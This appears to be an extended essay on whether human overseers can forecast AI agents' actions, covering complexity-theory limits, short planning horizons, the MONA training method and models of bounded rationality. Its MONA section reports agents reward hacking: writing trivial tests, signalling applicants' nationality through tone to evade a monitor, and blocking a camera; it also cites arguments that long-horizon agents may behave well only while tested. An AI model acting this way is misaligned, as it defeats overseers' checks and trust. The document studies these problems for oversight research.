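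Someone can also predict an agent's decisions in familiar situations without having its abilities. The physicist Seth Lloyd recalls that he used to study a restaurant's menu at length and then order the same dish every time. His wife always knew what he would have. She could have ordered for him without knowing how he weighed the options, but she might not have been able to predict his order at a new restaurant. Vinge's argument works only if the forecaster can predict the agent in every position it might face, including new ones.

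Even a weak agent can be hard to predict. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article on an AI that is less competent than a person overall but searches a part of the problem that people find difficult. Such an agent could surprise an overseer with more computing power. Comparing their total computing power would be misleading because her forecast depends on whether she can follow the agent's particular search.

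Yampolskiy's strongest point for oversight is his argument that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. Forecasting the outcome is therefore not always enough. How a chess program wins hardly matters, but a research leader who is sure that her software secretary will clear her inbox by Friday still needs to know whose requests it will refuse.

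### Running a copy

Arbital's version of the principle applies only to people predicting "without machine aid". This exception is important for software because an overseer may have an exact copy of the agent. If she gives the copy the same inputs and random numbers, it will make the same decisions. She can then make those decisions herself, as Yampolskiy's proof requires, but this leads to no contradiction because a superintelligence that is smarter than any person need not be smarter than a person who can consult a second superintelligence.

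To predict what an agent will do, a simulation of the agent has to finish before the agent acts. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine scanning a cook and his apartment in the evening and simulating both to find out what he will make for breakfast. The computer runs inside a locked safe because the experimenters don't know whether it will finish before he starts cooking. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing makes no difference to whether he chose freely. It would matter a great deal to an overseer, because a forecast that arrives after the agent has acted can't help her prevent anything.

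The copy also needs the same inputs as the real agent. An agent that runs commands on a computer chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so a copy that runs ahead has to guess the results. *ObsSpec* (2026) measures how well a small model can guess them, with the aim of speeding up agent training. In 47,762 attempts, the model's guess matched the real result exactly 66.4 per cent of the time. It did better on commands that display a file (80.0 per cent) than on those that run Python code (48.5 per cent). If the errors were independent, a copy relying on these guesses would have less than a 2 per cent chance of receiving ten correct results in a row. The chance of correctly forecasting the agent's actions may be higher, because a small mistake in a result won't always change what the agent does.

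When an overseer can't reproduce the agent's random numbers, she can run a copy of the agent many times and count how often it takes each action. This gives her good estimates for common actions but not for rare ones. If the agent does something harmful in an average of one run out of 100, she has a 37 per cent chance of not seeing it in 100 runs.

### Why there may be no shortcut

Running a copy takes about as much computation as the agent used, so an overseer would prefer a method that takes less. She might expect to find one if she has the agent's complete program. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with Alan Turing's warning about this expectation. Turing thought people underestimate how much machines can surprise them because they imagine that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

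Complexity theory is the study of how the time and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved one of its central results, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that for any ordinary limit on the number of steps, there are yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in slightly more steps than the limit, but that no program can solve in substantially fewer.

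Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the proof to what he calls deciders. A decider is anything that takes in a question and answers yes or no by a process that a computer could simulate. Each has a time limit T, and silence at the deadline counts as a no. Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question, which might begin like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
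|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | no |

Suppose someone has a general method for predicting any entry in the table within time T. We can use it to build a contrarian decider. Given question 1, the contrarian predicts how decider 1 would answer and gives the opposite answer. It does the same with question 2 and decider 2, and so on, so its answers begin no, no, yes. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrarian also finishes within the limit and must have its own row in the table. Say it is row 50. On question 50, the contrarian has to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, which is impossible. So no such method can exist, and Lloyd concludes that any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than they take to decide.

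Lloyd's conclusion seems to contradict Dennett's. He says people blame unpredictable behaviour on irrationality, but it is when we reason logically from step to step that our behaviour becomes provably unpredictable. His proof doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a decider that followed a long and pointless procedure could be just as hard to predict. The theorem shows that rationality doesn't guarantee a shortcut for predicting an agent, but not that rational agents are harder to predict than irrational ones.

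### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every general forecasting method is too slow for some decider on some question, and the proof constructs a decider to defeat each method. An overseer only needs a method that works for her agent on the tasks it will actually face. Lloyd says that a thermostat is fully predictable, and his lunch order shows that some decisions by complicated deciders are predictable too. He also claims that anyone who predicts our decisions must "on average" put in at least as much effort as we do, but the proof shows only that they must sometimes do so.

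The theorem also describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, so it may be a poor guide to a problem of a given size. Aaronson gives the example of two algorithms, one taking 1.00000001^*n* steps and the other *n*^10000, where *n* is the size of the problem. The first counts as inefficient because it grows exponentially, and the second counts as efficient, but in practice the first would be much faster. An agent that only ever faces a few hundred situations is an even clearer exception, because an overseer could run it on all of them in advance, record the results and look up each forecast immediately.

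Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, suspects more broadly that the behaviour of many systems, including human beings, is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it without simulating the process in full detail. If this is true of AI agents, shortcuts for predicting them will be rare in ordinary cases as well as in the worst ones. Krumm and Müller note that Wolfram gave examples of irreducibility but no exact definition. Others have since proposed one, but it is unclear how many processes satisfy it.

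### Counting the overseer's work

The time needed to follow a search by hand is easier to calculate. If an agent has three options at each step, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of four steps and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of ten. An overseer who needs ten seconds to consider each sequence could check the four-step search in less than 14 minutes, but the ten-step search would take her 164 hours, or about four working weeks. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish the ten-step search in 0.06 seconds.

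Each further step also triples the agent's work, so an agent that checks lines a thousand times faster than the overseer can look only about six steps further ahead in the same time. A large advantage in computing power may therefore give the agent a fairly small advantage in planning depth.

In practice, neither of them has to check every line. According to a column published by the American Mathematical Society, human players use experience and imagination to consider only the more plausible moves, while computers lack these and compensate by searching much more widely. Suppose our overseer can safely dismiss one of the three options at every step. The ten-step search then has 1,024 lines, which she can check in less than three hours. But the agent may be able to dismiss the same options. If it still has time for 59,049 lines, it can then look 15 steps ahead, and following that search would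 take her 91 hours. The agent may also pick an option she dismissed, which would make her forecast wrong however carefully she checked the rest.

A good value estimate further reduces the planning an agent has to do, as MuZero's two-step planning in Go showed, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent easier to predict. An overseer could write out a two-step tree, but she would also need MuZero's value estimates for the final positions. If she had those estimates, she could predict its moves with very little search.

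### How well cheaper forecasters do

Some software engineers have tested how well a fast model can predict a slower one, because correct guesses let a computer start on an agent's next step early. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose chess moves with high reasoning effort, while the same model, with low effort and a prompt designed for speed, tried to guess them. The low-effort version made three guesses per move and included the right one 54.7 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs of 30 steps. Much less reasoning was therefore enough to anticipate more than half of these moves, although three guesses made this easier than one would have, and some of the moves may have been obvious.

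In a simulated online shop, the models that Ye and colleagues tested predicted between 22 and 38 per cent of the agent's requests to the shop's software. Stronger models did better, which fits this view. However, the models also had to guess what the customer would say, so not all of their misses reflect a lack of insight into the agent.

A forecaster can also learn from experience to predict an agent better, without becoming a stronger model, much as Lloyd's wife did. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged forecasting model, GPT-4.1-mini, records of the agent's earlier tasks and of the model's own wrong guesses. The share of GPT-5-mini's read-only actions on websites that it predicted exactly rose from 19.8 per cent to as much as 23.7 per cent. For a customer-service agent running on the newer GPT-5.4, the share rose from 12.7 to 19.9 per cent. Most forecasts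 were still wrong, but a prediction counted as correct only if it matched every detail of the action.

Lloyd says that no general method can determine in advance which decisions are predictable, but forecasters can do better than this suggests in particular settings. Ye and colleagues estimated how likely each guess about a chess move was to be correct, and followed only those with a probability above 50 per cent. This saved more time than always following one or two guesses, and cost less. An overseer could use such estimates to decide which of an agent's actions to check herself.

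### A limit relative to the overseer's

If this view is right, whether a planning limit helps depends on who is forecasting. Suppose an overseer has time to check 100 lines and has no other way to predict the agent. Cutting the agent's search from ten steps to eight leaves 6,561 lines, still far too many. Cutting it to four leaves few enough for her to check, and cutting it to three gives no further benefit. Better software for checking lines could help her as much as a shallower search would. In either case, she also needs to know how the agent searches and how it judges the positions where it stops. Otherwise, she may check enough lines and still predict the wrong action.

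A machine that can simulate the agent solves only part of the research leader's problem. She could run a copy of her software secretary on last year's letters and find out which ones it would have declined, but not why. To find out whether it declined a letter because of its tone, sender or date, she would have to change each of these and run the copy again, and her conclusions might not hold for a letter unlike any she had tried.

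Krumm and Müller conjecture that this difficulty is typical. They think a machine that can reproduce the output of any program must simulate most programs step by step to do so. They have not proved this, and even a suitable formal statement has been hard to find. If they are right, an exact forecast will usually require something about as complicated as the agent, and an overseer who wants an explanation she can follow will have to accept a rougher forecast. Sometimes a rough forecast is enough. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers use Kepler's laws to predict a gas planet's orbit very well without tracking its molecules.

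## The view that short planning horizons keep agents foreseeable

An overseer who can't repeat an agent's search might still foresee what the agent will do if it never looks far ahead, because such an agent has no reason to do something strange today for the sake of a reward next month. Some supporters of short horizons want to change which outcomes count for an agent during training, and others want to stop developers from building capable agents that plan far ahead. How much either change helps the overseer depends partly on whether she knows the agent's exact horizon.

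### The corridor at three depths

Suppose the agent treats every square where its search stops as equally good, and its discount factor is above 0.3. What it does then depends on its planning depth:

| Planning depth | Rewards the search finds | First step | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | depends on the tie-break | 3 or 10 |
| 2 | 3 | left | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 and 10 | right | 10 |

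At a depth of one, both first steps look equally good, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties. If it always breaks them to the right, it walks to square +2, finds the 10 beside it and ends up with more than the agent that looks two steps ahead. If it tosses a coin, half the time it steps left and then takes the 3. Otherwise it steps to square +1, where a second toss sends it either back to the start or on towards the 10. Its chance *p* of ending with the 3 therefore satisfies *p* = 1/2 + *p*/4, which gives *p* = 2/3.

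An overseer might think that depths of one, two and three are equally likely and that the agent tosses a coin to break ties. Her probability that it first steps left is then (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3, or one half. She can predict the first step no better than a coin toss would, although at two of the three depths that step is certain. If she learned the depth from the designer or inferred it from the agent's behaviour, her average probability score would improve from 0.69 to 0.23.

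An overseer who knew only that the agent looks at least three steps ahead would correctly forecast its first step, route and reward. In this corridor, then, knowing this is more useful than knowing that the agent looks at most three steps ahead. A short horizon simplifies the agent's search, but it also makes the agent's choice depend on exactly where the search stops.

Tie-breaks matter in larger problems too. Kroer and Sandholm's *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* studies how to play against an opponent who can look only a few moves ahead. It presents algorithms for opponents who break ties in the other player's favour, against the other player, or by a fixed rule.

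### Fewer policies to consider

The mathematical case for short horizons comes from a theorem that Jiang and colleagues proved for another purpose. They wanted to explain why an agent with an inaccurate model of the world often does better if it plans with a smaller discount factor than the one its designers use to judge it.

The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a set of states S and a set of actions A. Each action in each state has a fixed immediate reward. A policy names one action for every state, and which policy is best depends on the discount factor γ and on where the actions lead. Let Π(γ) be the set of policies that are optimal for at least one way the actions might lead from state to state. The theorem has three parts:

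1. If every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, Π(0) contains exactly one policy.
2. If γ ≤ γ′ < 1, every policy in Π(γ) is also in Π(γ′).
3. If the best immediate reward is higher in some states than in others, then for some γ below 1, Π(γ) contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.

The first part holds because an agent with γ = 0 takes the highest immediate reward, regardless of where its actions lead. To prove the second, Jiang and colleagues start with a world where some policy is optimal at γ and add a chance that each action leaves the agent in the same state. A more patient agent in this slower world ranks all policies as the less patient agent did in the original. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 in the original world is also optimal at γ = 0.9 once every action has an extra 8/9 chance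 of leaving the agent where it was.

The third part relies on building a world to suit almost any policy. In that world, an agent that follows the policy reaches the state with the best reward and stays there, while an agent that departs from it gets stuck in a state with a lower reward. A patient enough agent will therefore follow the policy, whatever reward it gives up now.

Suppose an overseer knows the rewards but not what the agent believes about where its actions lead. Π(γ) is then the list of policies that, as far as she knows, the agent might follow. Lowering the discount factor γ can shorten this list but never lengthen it. With ten states and two actions, as in some of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, there are 1,024 possible policies. Her list contains only one of them at γ = 0, provided there are no ties, and at least 256 when γ is close enough to 1.

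The list can grow long even at short horizons. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted future rewards that follow two actions can differ by at most γ/(1 − γ). The overseer can therefore rule out any action whose immediate reward falls short of the best by more than that amount. At γ = 0.1 the amount is 0.11, so she can rule out a good deal. At γ = 0.5, which is usually converted to a horizon of two steps, the amount is 1 and this test rules out nothing. The world that Jiang and colleagues built for the third part works at any γ above 0.5 if one state offers a reward of 1 and another offers nothing.

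The condition about ties also excludes many practical tasks. The corridor agent gets no reward for its first step in either direction, so at γ = 0 both directions are optimal and the overseer has to consider each. Such ties occur at almost every step of a task that gives reward only on completion.

The overseer also has to know the rewards. Jiang and colleagues note that if the rewards could vary along with the dynamics, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. This was the difficulty with the medical assistant. Its overseer didn't know how well it expected each treatment to work, and it made only one decision per patient, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have helped her.

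Finally, the theorem applies to the reward horizon, not planning depth. An agent that searches one step ahead behaves like an agent with γ = 0 if it has no value estimates, but it may behave differently if it has trained value estimates like MuZero's.

### Training on approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method meant to prevent reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough on its own, so a person who checks the actions one at a time may find nothing wrong.

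Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the present one. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later ones with an overseer's judgement:

Ordinary training: r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(step after) + …

MONA: r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer bases her approval on how much she expects the action to improve the agent's future prospects, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to complete long tasks, but only through steps that look useful to her. If she doesn't understand a scheme, it earns no extra approval, so training gives the agent no reason to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the action she is judging.

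Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored each test for correctness, but nobody scored how much of the problem the tests covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. MONA earned a lower measured reward but produced better code, as judged by thorough tests the researchers had kept back. To leave room for improvement, they had initially prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer", and they think this affected what it learned.

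The second environment was a loan office. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, whereas a positive cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and as a cause for concern for an English one, and the monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

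The third environment was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into the hole, and the run ended when the camera saw a block go in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the copy's decision. The model again learned to hide the nationality, because the copy responded to the tone of the text. The training horizon was as short as before, so a short horizon was not enough by itself to prevent this.

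These experiments measured whether agents exploited their rewards, not whether people could forecast their actions. An overseer may not foresee an action she would approve of, because she would approve of several others equally or would never have thought of it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a stricter kind of approval, in which she works out how she would finish the task herself and approves an action only if it would help her do so. That should bring the agent's plans closer to ones she could predict. But Farquhar and colleagues consider it too restrictive for most purposes, and their main experiments rewarded any step that seemed useful.

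### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

Developers can choose whether to use MONA, but Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) want governments to restrict which agents developers may build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, they argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this. They therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted" to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

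An overseer who relies on a record of good behaviour assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it. An agent with a long planning horizon could gain by behaving well only until the tests are over, but one that counts only the next few steps would have to give up a reward now for a benefit that comes too late for it to count. On this view, a short-horizon agent's record is better evidence of what it will do, at least in conditions like those of the test.

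By July 2026, the citation database Scopus listed 32 citations of Cohen and colleagues, so other researchers have noticed the proposal, though they may not agree with it. *Position* (2025) instead argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could apply this standard more easily, because they can count the actions an agent takes between human checks but may not be able to tell how far ahead a learned planner looks. The two standards would also cover different agents. A simple program can adjust a thermostat autonomously for years without planning ahead, and an agent that stops for permission after every action might have planned the next hundred.

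### Forecasting past the end of the plan

To forecast beyond the end of an agent's three-step plan, an overseer has to predict its next plan, which depends on where the first one has taken it. Suppose she wants to forecast 30 steps of such an agent and has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each plan correctly, with independent errors. If the agent completes each plan before making another, it plans ten times, and she has about a 60 per cent chance of getting the whole sequence right. If it replans after every step, it plans 30 times, and her chance falls to about 21 per cent.

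Small disturbances make this worse. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the corridor agent one square just before it first plans. With a depth of two, the agent normally takes the 3, but a push to the right brings the 10 within reach of its search, so it goes there instead. With a depth of three, it normally takes the 10, but a push to the left puts the 10 four steps away, so it takes the 3. After the same push, an agent with a depth of four and γ = 0.9 would compare 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 with 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and turn back for the 10. An overseer could forecast that agent's final reward without knowing about the wind. A long horizon can therefore make outcomes easier to forecast, because the agent corrects for accidents on the way to its goal.

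Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem with a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which only the rewards for the next few steps count. Later rewards can still matter indirectly, because they affect what the agent will do at later steps, and this changes how much it can expect to earn within the present limit. The researchers expect this compromise to be less dangerous than full long-term training, but they call its effects hard to predict.

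Supporters of short horizons can reply that an overseer doesn't need a 30-step forecast if she can check the agent every three steps. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes path-finding programs that alternate between searching the area around them and moving, with a guaranteed upper limit on the search before each move. Such a limit would help an overseer who has time to check each move, but the research leader with the software secretary wouldn't have that time.

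### Losses pushed out of sight

An agent with a fixed planning depth may also act strangely to push a loss past the point where its planning stops. Suppose a chess program looks three half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, and its bishop has no escape. After any quiet move, the program finds that the opponent will take the bishop on the second half-move. But if it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to deal with, the loss of the bishop moves to the fourth half-move, which the search doesn't reach. The program counts only the loss of the pawn, so it gives the pawn up. On its next turn it faces the same problem and may give up another.

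Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, named this the horizon effect in 1973. It could also happen outside games. A bookkeeping agent that looks 30 days ahead might pay this month's bill with an expensive loan due in six weeks, then do the same next month. Neither the agent nor an overseer who expected a short-sighted agent to behave simply would foresee the growing debt.

An overseer who knows how many moves ahead an agent searches may be able to forecast even the mistakes this limit causes. People who play against chess programs have long exploited the limit by building up an advantage so slowly that the threat stays beyond the program's search depth until it is too late. Many programs reduce this horizon effect by searching further when a position is unstable, for instance when one side is about to capture a piece, and stopping earlier when it is quiet. This makes the mistakes harder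 to forecast, because the overseer can no longer describe the agent's depth with a single number.

### When deeper search chooses worse

In some problems, an agent with a short horizon is not simply a weaker version of the same agent with a long one. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, analysed a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau's program estimated the value of a position by counting the 1s in it, which is much more accurate near the end of the game.

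Nau calculated how often the program would choose correctly when one of its two moves led to a forced win and the other to a forced loss. With 15 moves left, it was right 58.8 per cent of the time if it looked one move ahead, but only 50.1 per cent if it looked 13 moves ahead. Over most of the range, each extra move of search brought its accuracy closer to 50 per cent. It became reliable only when its search reached the last move or two.

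Nau then changed Pearl's game so that good positions tended to lead to other good positions, as they do in chess. With 14 moves left, the program's success rate rose from 87.7 per cent at a search depth of one to 98.1 per cent at a depth of 12. He concluded that deeper search probably fails in the original game because the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated.

The effect, known as lookahead pathology, also occurs outside invented games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where it occurs in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, studied it on a large scale in path-finding, where a program has no opponent.

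Better value estimates don't always stop extra search from making an agent's choices worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved that this can happen with UCT, a search method similar to MuZero's that averages the results of its simulations, even if it knows the true value of every position it examines. Their proof covers games where any mistake by a winning player loses, with UCT set to spread its search very widely. Deep in such a game, winning positions become about equally common after good and bad moves, so the averages no longer distinguish the moves. In their experiments, the problem often appeared at much less extreme settings.

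Pathology gives the view some support. An overseer who can work out the right move in Pearl's game will predict a shallow program's moves better than a deep one's, unless the deep one searches almost to the end of the game. But she can't assume that reducing an agent's depth will make it less capable, or that increasing it will make it more capable. Either change could alter which mistakes the agent makes, so her experience of it at one depth may be a poor guide to its behaviour at another.

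### What a short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves, known as Move 37, looked like a blunder to top players until they understood it after the game. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Blocking the move would have had no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a rough guide to what people want, an incomprehensible strategy might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

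The cost also depends on how good the approval is. In the grid experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead training took into account. The more errors they added, the longer the horizon an agent needed to do the task well, but agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without hacking.

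A short horizon doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm in a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. Those steps might have to be small for a very capable agent. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will have no long-term plans. It removes one reason for training to produce them, but the agent may have acquired such plans elsewhere.

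Shortening the horizon sometimes doesn't hurt an agent's performance. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems and gave their agents a limited amount of data about each. The agents did best on average with a discount factor well below the 0.99 used to judge them, because a long horizon led them to rely on errors in their models. The researchers also tested the planning algorithm UCT on a larger problem with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per decision, and a moderate planning depth gave the best results every time.

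In both experiments, however, the best horizon grew as the agents got more data or ran more simulations, so developers who want the best performance will have a reason to lengthen the horizon as their agents improve. With an accurate model, a short horizon generally reduces performance. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* shows that features of the rewards and of how actions change the state can limit this loss. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on the systems of their day, for which they thought better monitoring would usually be enough. They intend it for much more capable agents, but it could also make those agents miss more good strategies that no overseer would have thought of.

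## The view that an agent's limits can be measured and used to forecast it

An overseer who can't choose how far ahead an agent looks may still be able to estimate it from what the agent does. On this view, the limit is another unknown, like the agent's goal. The agent doesn't have to be rational, short-sighted or slower than the overseer, as long as its limit produces mistakes that follow a pattern. How well this works depends on the kind of pattern she looks for, and the most common choice is very simple.

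### Mistakes as random noise

In a Boltzmann model, the probability that an agent picks an action grows exponentially with the action's value:

P(*a*) = exp(β V(*a*)) / Σ exp(β V(*b*))

V(*a*) is how well things will go if the agent takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible, and the sum covers every action *b* open to it. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. In the corridor, if we ignore discounting, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 3. The model gives "left" a probability of 33 per cent at β = 0.1 and 3 per cent at β = 0.5.

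The model is easy to fit because it has only one parameter, and it reflects the sensible idea that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Researchers still use it. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the formula to agents with mistaken beliefs and scores each action by the estimated cost of the best remaining plan.

The flaw in the Boltzmann model is that the probability of a mistake depends only on what the actions are worth, not on how hard the better one is to find. Suppose the reward of 10 moves from the third square on the right to the thirtieth. Moves carry no penalty, so without discounting both directions are worth what they were before, and the forecast stays the same. But an agent now has to search ten times as deep to find the 10. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates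 the problem with two mazes. In the first, the agent can easily find both a blue star and an orange one, and it goes for the orange one. In the second, the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue one, a change that no Boltzmann model can explain.

A Boltzmann model also treats a consistent mistake as random. If the corridor agent looks two steps ahead, it goes left every time. For an overseer who knows that the agent prefers 10 to 3, the best-fitting nonnegative β is 0, which gives left and right equal probability. Her probability score stays at 0.69 however many runs she watches. She could fit this corridor perfectly with a negative β, but she would then expect the agent to avoid the 10 even when standing next to it, whereas an agent with a planning depth of two would take it.

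Finally, an overseer must know the true value of every action to use the formula, so if she can't find the best move herself, it helps her no more than the intentional stance does.

### Adding up the possible stopping times

Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a search that stops early. Their latent inference budget model applies to agents that use an anytime algorithm, which computes a series of intermediate results, each from the last with a small, fixed amount of work. The algorithm can be stopped at any point, and its latest result is enough to choose an action. Searching one step deeper at a time roughly fits this description, as does adding simulations one at a time to a search tree like MuZero's.

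The model assumes that before each action the agent draws a budget *b* from some probability distribution, runs the algorithm for that long and acts on the result. The observer can't see the budget, so she considers every possible one and weights it by its probability:

P(*a*) = Σ P(*b*) × P(*a* | *b*)

Here P(*a* | *b*) is the probability that the algorithm leads to action *a* if it stops after *b* steps. This sum would normally take a lot of computation, because she would have to repeat the agent's search for each budget. With an anytime algorithm, she needs to run only the longest search, which also gives her the results for the shorter ones. She then adjusts the budget distribution, and her estimate of the agent's rewards if she doesn't know them, to make the actions she has observed as probable as possible under the model.

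The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the overseer thinks depths of one, two and three are equally likely, and sees the agent take one step left. As before, an agent that finds no reward tosses a coin. She multiplies each prior probability by the probability of "left" at that depth, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Planning depth | Probability before | Chance of stepping left | Probability after |
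|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

She now forecasts the same agent in a second corridor, where the reward of 3 is on square −1 and the reward of 10 is on square +3. At a depth of one or two, the agent finds only the 3 and goes left, while at a depth of three it finds both and goes right. Before she saw the first corridor, she would have given "left" a probability of 2/3. Now that she has ruled out a depth of three, she can be certain the agent will go left.

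She was a little lucky. If the agent had stepped right in the first corridor, she would have ruled out a depth of two, and a depth of three would have become twice as likely as a depth of one. She would then have forecast a right step in the second corridor with a probability of 2/3, no more confident than her original forecast. The two possible first steps are equally likely, so on average one observation improves her probability score from 0.64 to 0.32.

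All this assumes the agent plans to the same depth in both corridors. If it draws a new depth for each step, as in Jacob and colleagues' model, the overseer can learn from a step how deeply the agent planned for it, but not how deeply it will plan for the next. An overseer who already knew that the agent draws each depth equally often would learn nothing useful from the first corridor, and would still give "left" a probability of 2/3. Measuring a limit is most useful when the limit is stable or changes for reasons the overseer can observe.

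### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, judged the squares where they stopped by their distance from the exits and the exits' rewards, and favoured actions that led to better squares. The researchers then measured how often each model predicted an agent's next action in situations it hadn't seen before:

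| Model of the agent | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|
| No lookahead | 5% |
| Fixed lookahead of 20 steps | 16% |
| Boltzmann model | 20% |
| Latent inference budget model | 44% |

The new model also recovered each agent's budget almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann parameter was about the same for an agent that looked 1 step ahead as for one that looked 20. But the researchers had generated the agents from the model's own assumptions, including the exact formula for judging a square, and they describe the test as a check under ideal conditions. Even so, more than half of the forecasts were wrong. They attribute this to errors in the estimated rewards, though the agents also chose partly at random, so no forecaster could have been right every time.

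The results for people are much closer. In one test, a speaker described a colour so that a listener could pick it out from two others. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person would understand the words. Jacob and colleagues used nearly 47,000 rounds of recorded games to predict which colour the speaker meant. When they fitted separate budgets to players of different skill, their model was right 84.0 per cent of the time and a Boltzmann version 83.9 per cent. When they grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the Boltzmann version was more accurate, at 83.5 per cent against 82.7 per cent. A model with no such reasoning was right 83.3 per cent of the time, so neither model improved on it by more than 0.7 percentage points.

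In chess, the researchers predicted people's moves from a data set of about 75,000, after training a network to imitate players on about 6 million others. The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of moves. Adding a tree search with a budget fitted to players of each strength raised this to 44.17 per cent. The rival method here used the same kind of search, rather than a Boltzmann model, but fitted how readily players explore unpromising moves. It reached 43.77 per cent, so estimating the budget gave four more correct forecasts per thousand moves than the best existing approach. Most of the accuracy came from imitating similar players.

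The estimated budgets are more impressive than the accuracy. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as one would expect if they measured how much people think. The weakest players of the colour game seemed to use words literally, while better ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. An overseer could use such a pattern to forecast the direction in which an agent's behaviour will change when it gets more time, even if she can't forecast its next move much better.

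### Following an agent as it replans

A single number for depth is not enough to describe an agent that makes part of a plan, carries it out and then plans again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this process. When the agent has no plan for its present situation, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may examine. The budget is drawn as if each state examined had a fixed chance of producing a stop signal, and the search ended after a set number of signals. In most of the experiments, that chance was 0.05 and the search ended at the second signal, which gives an average budget of 38 states and makes very short and very long searches uncommon.

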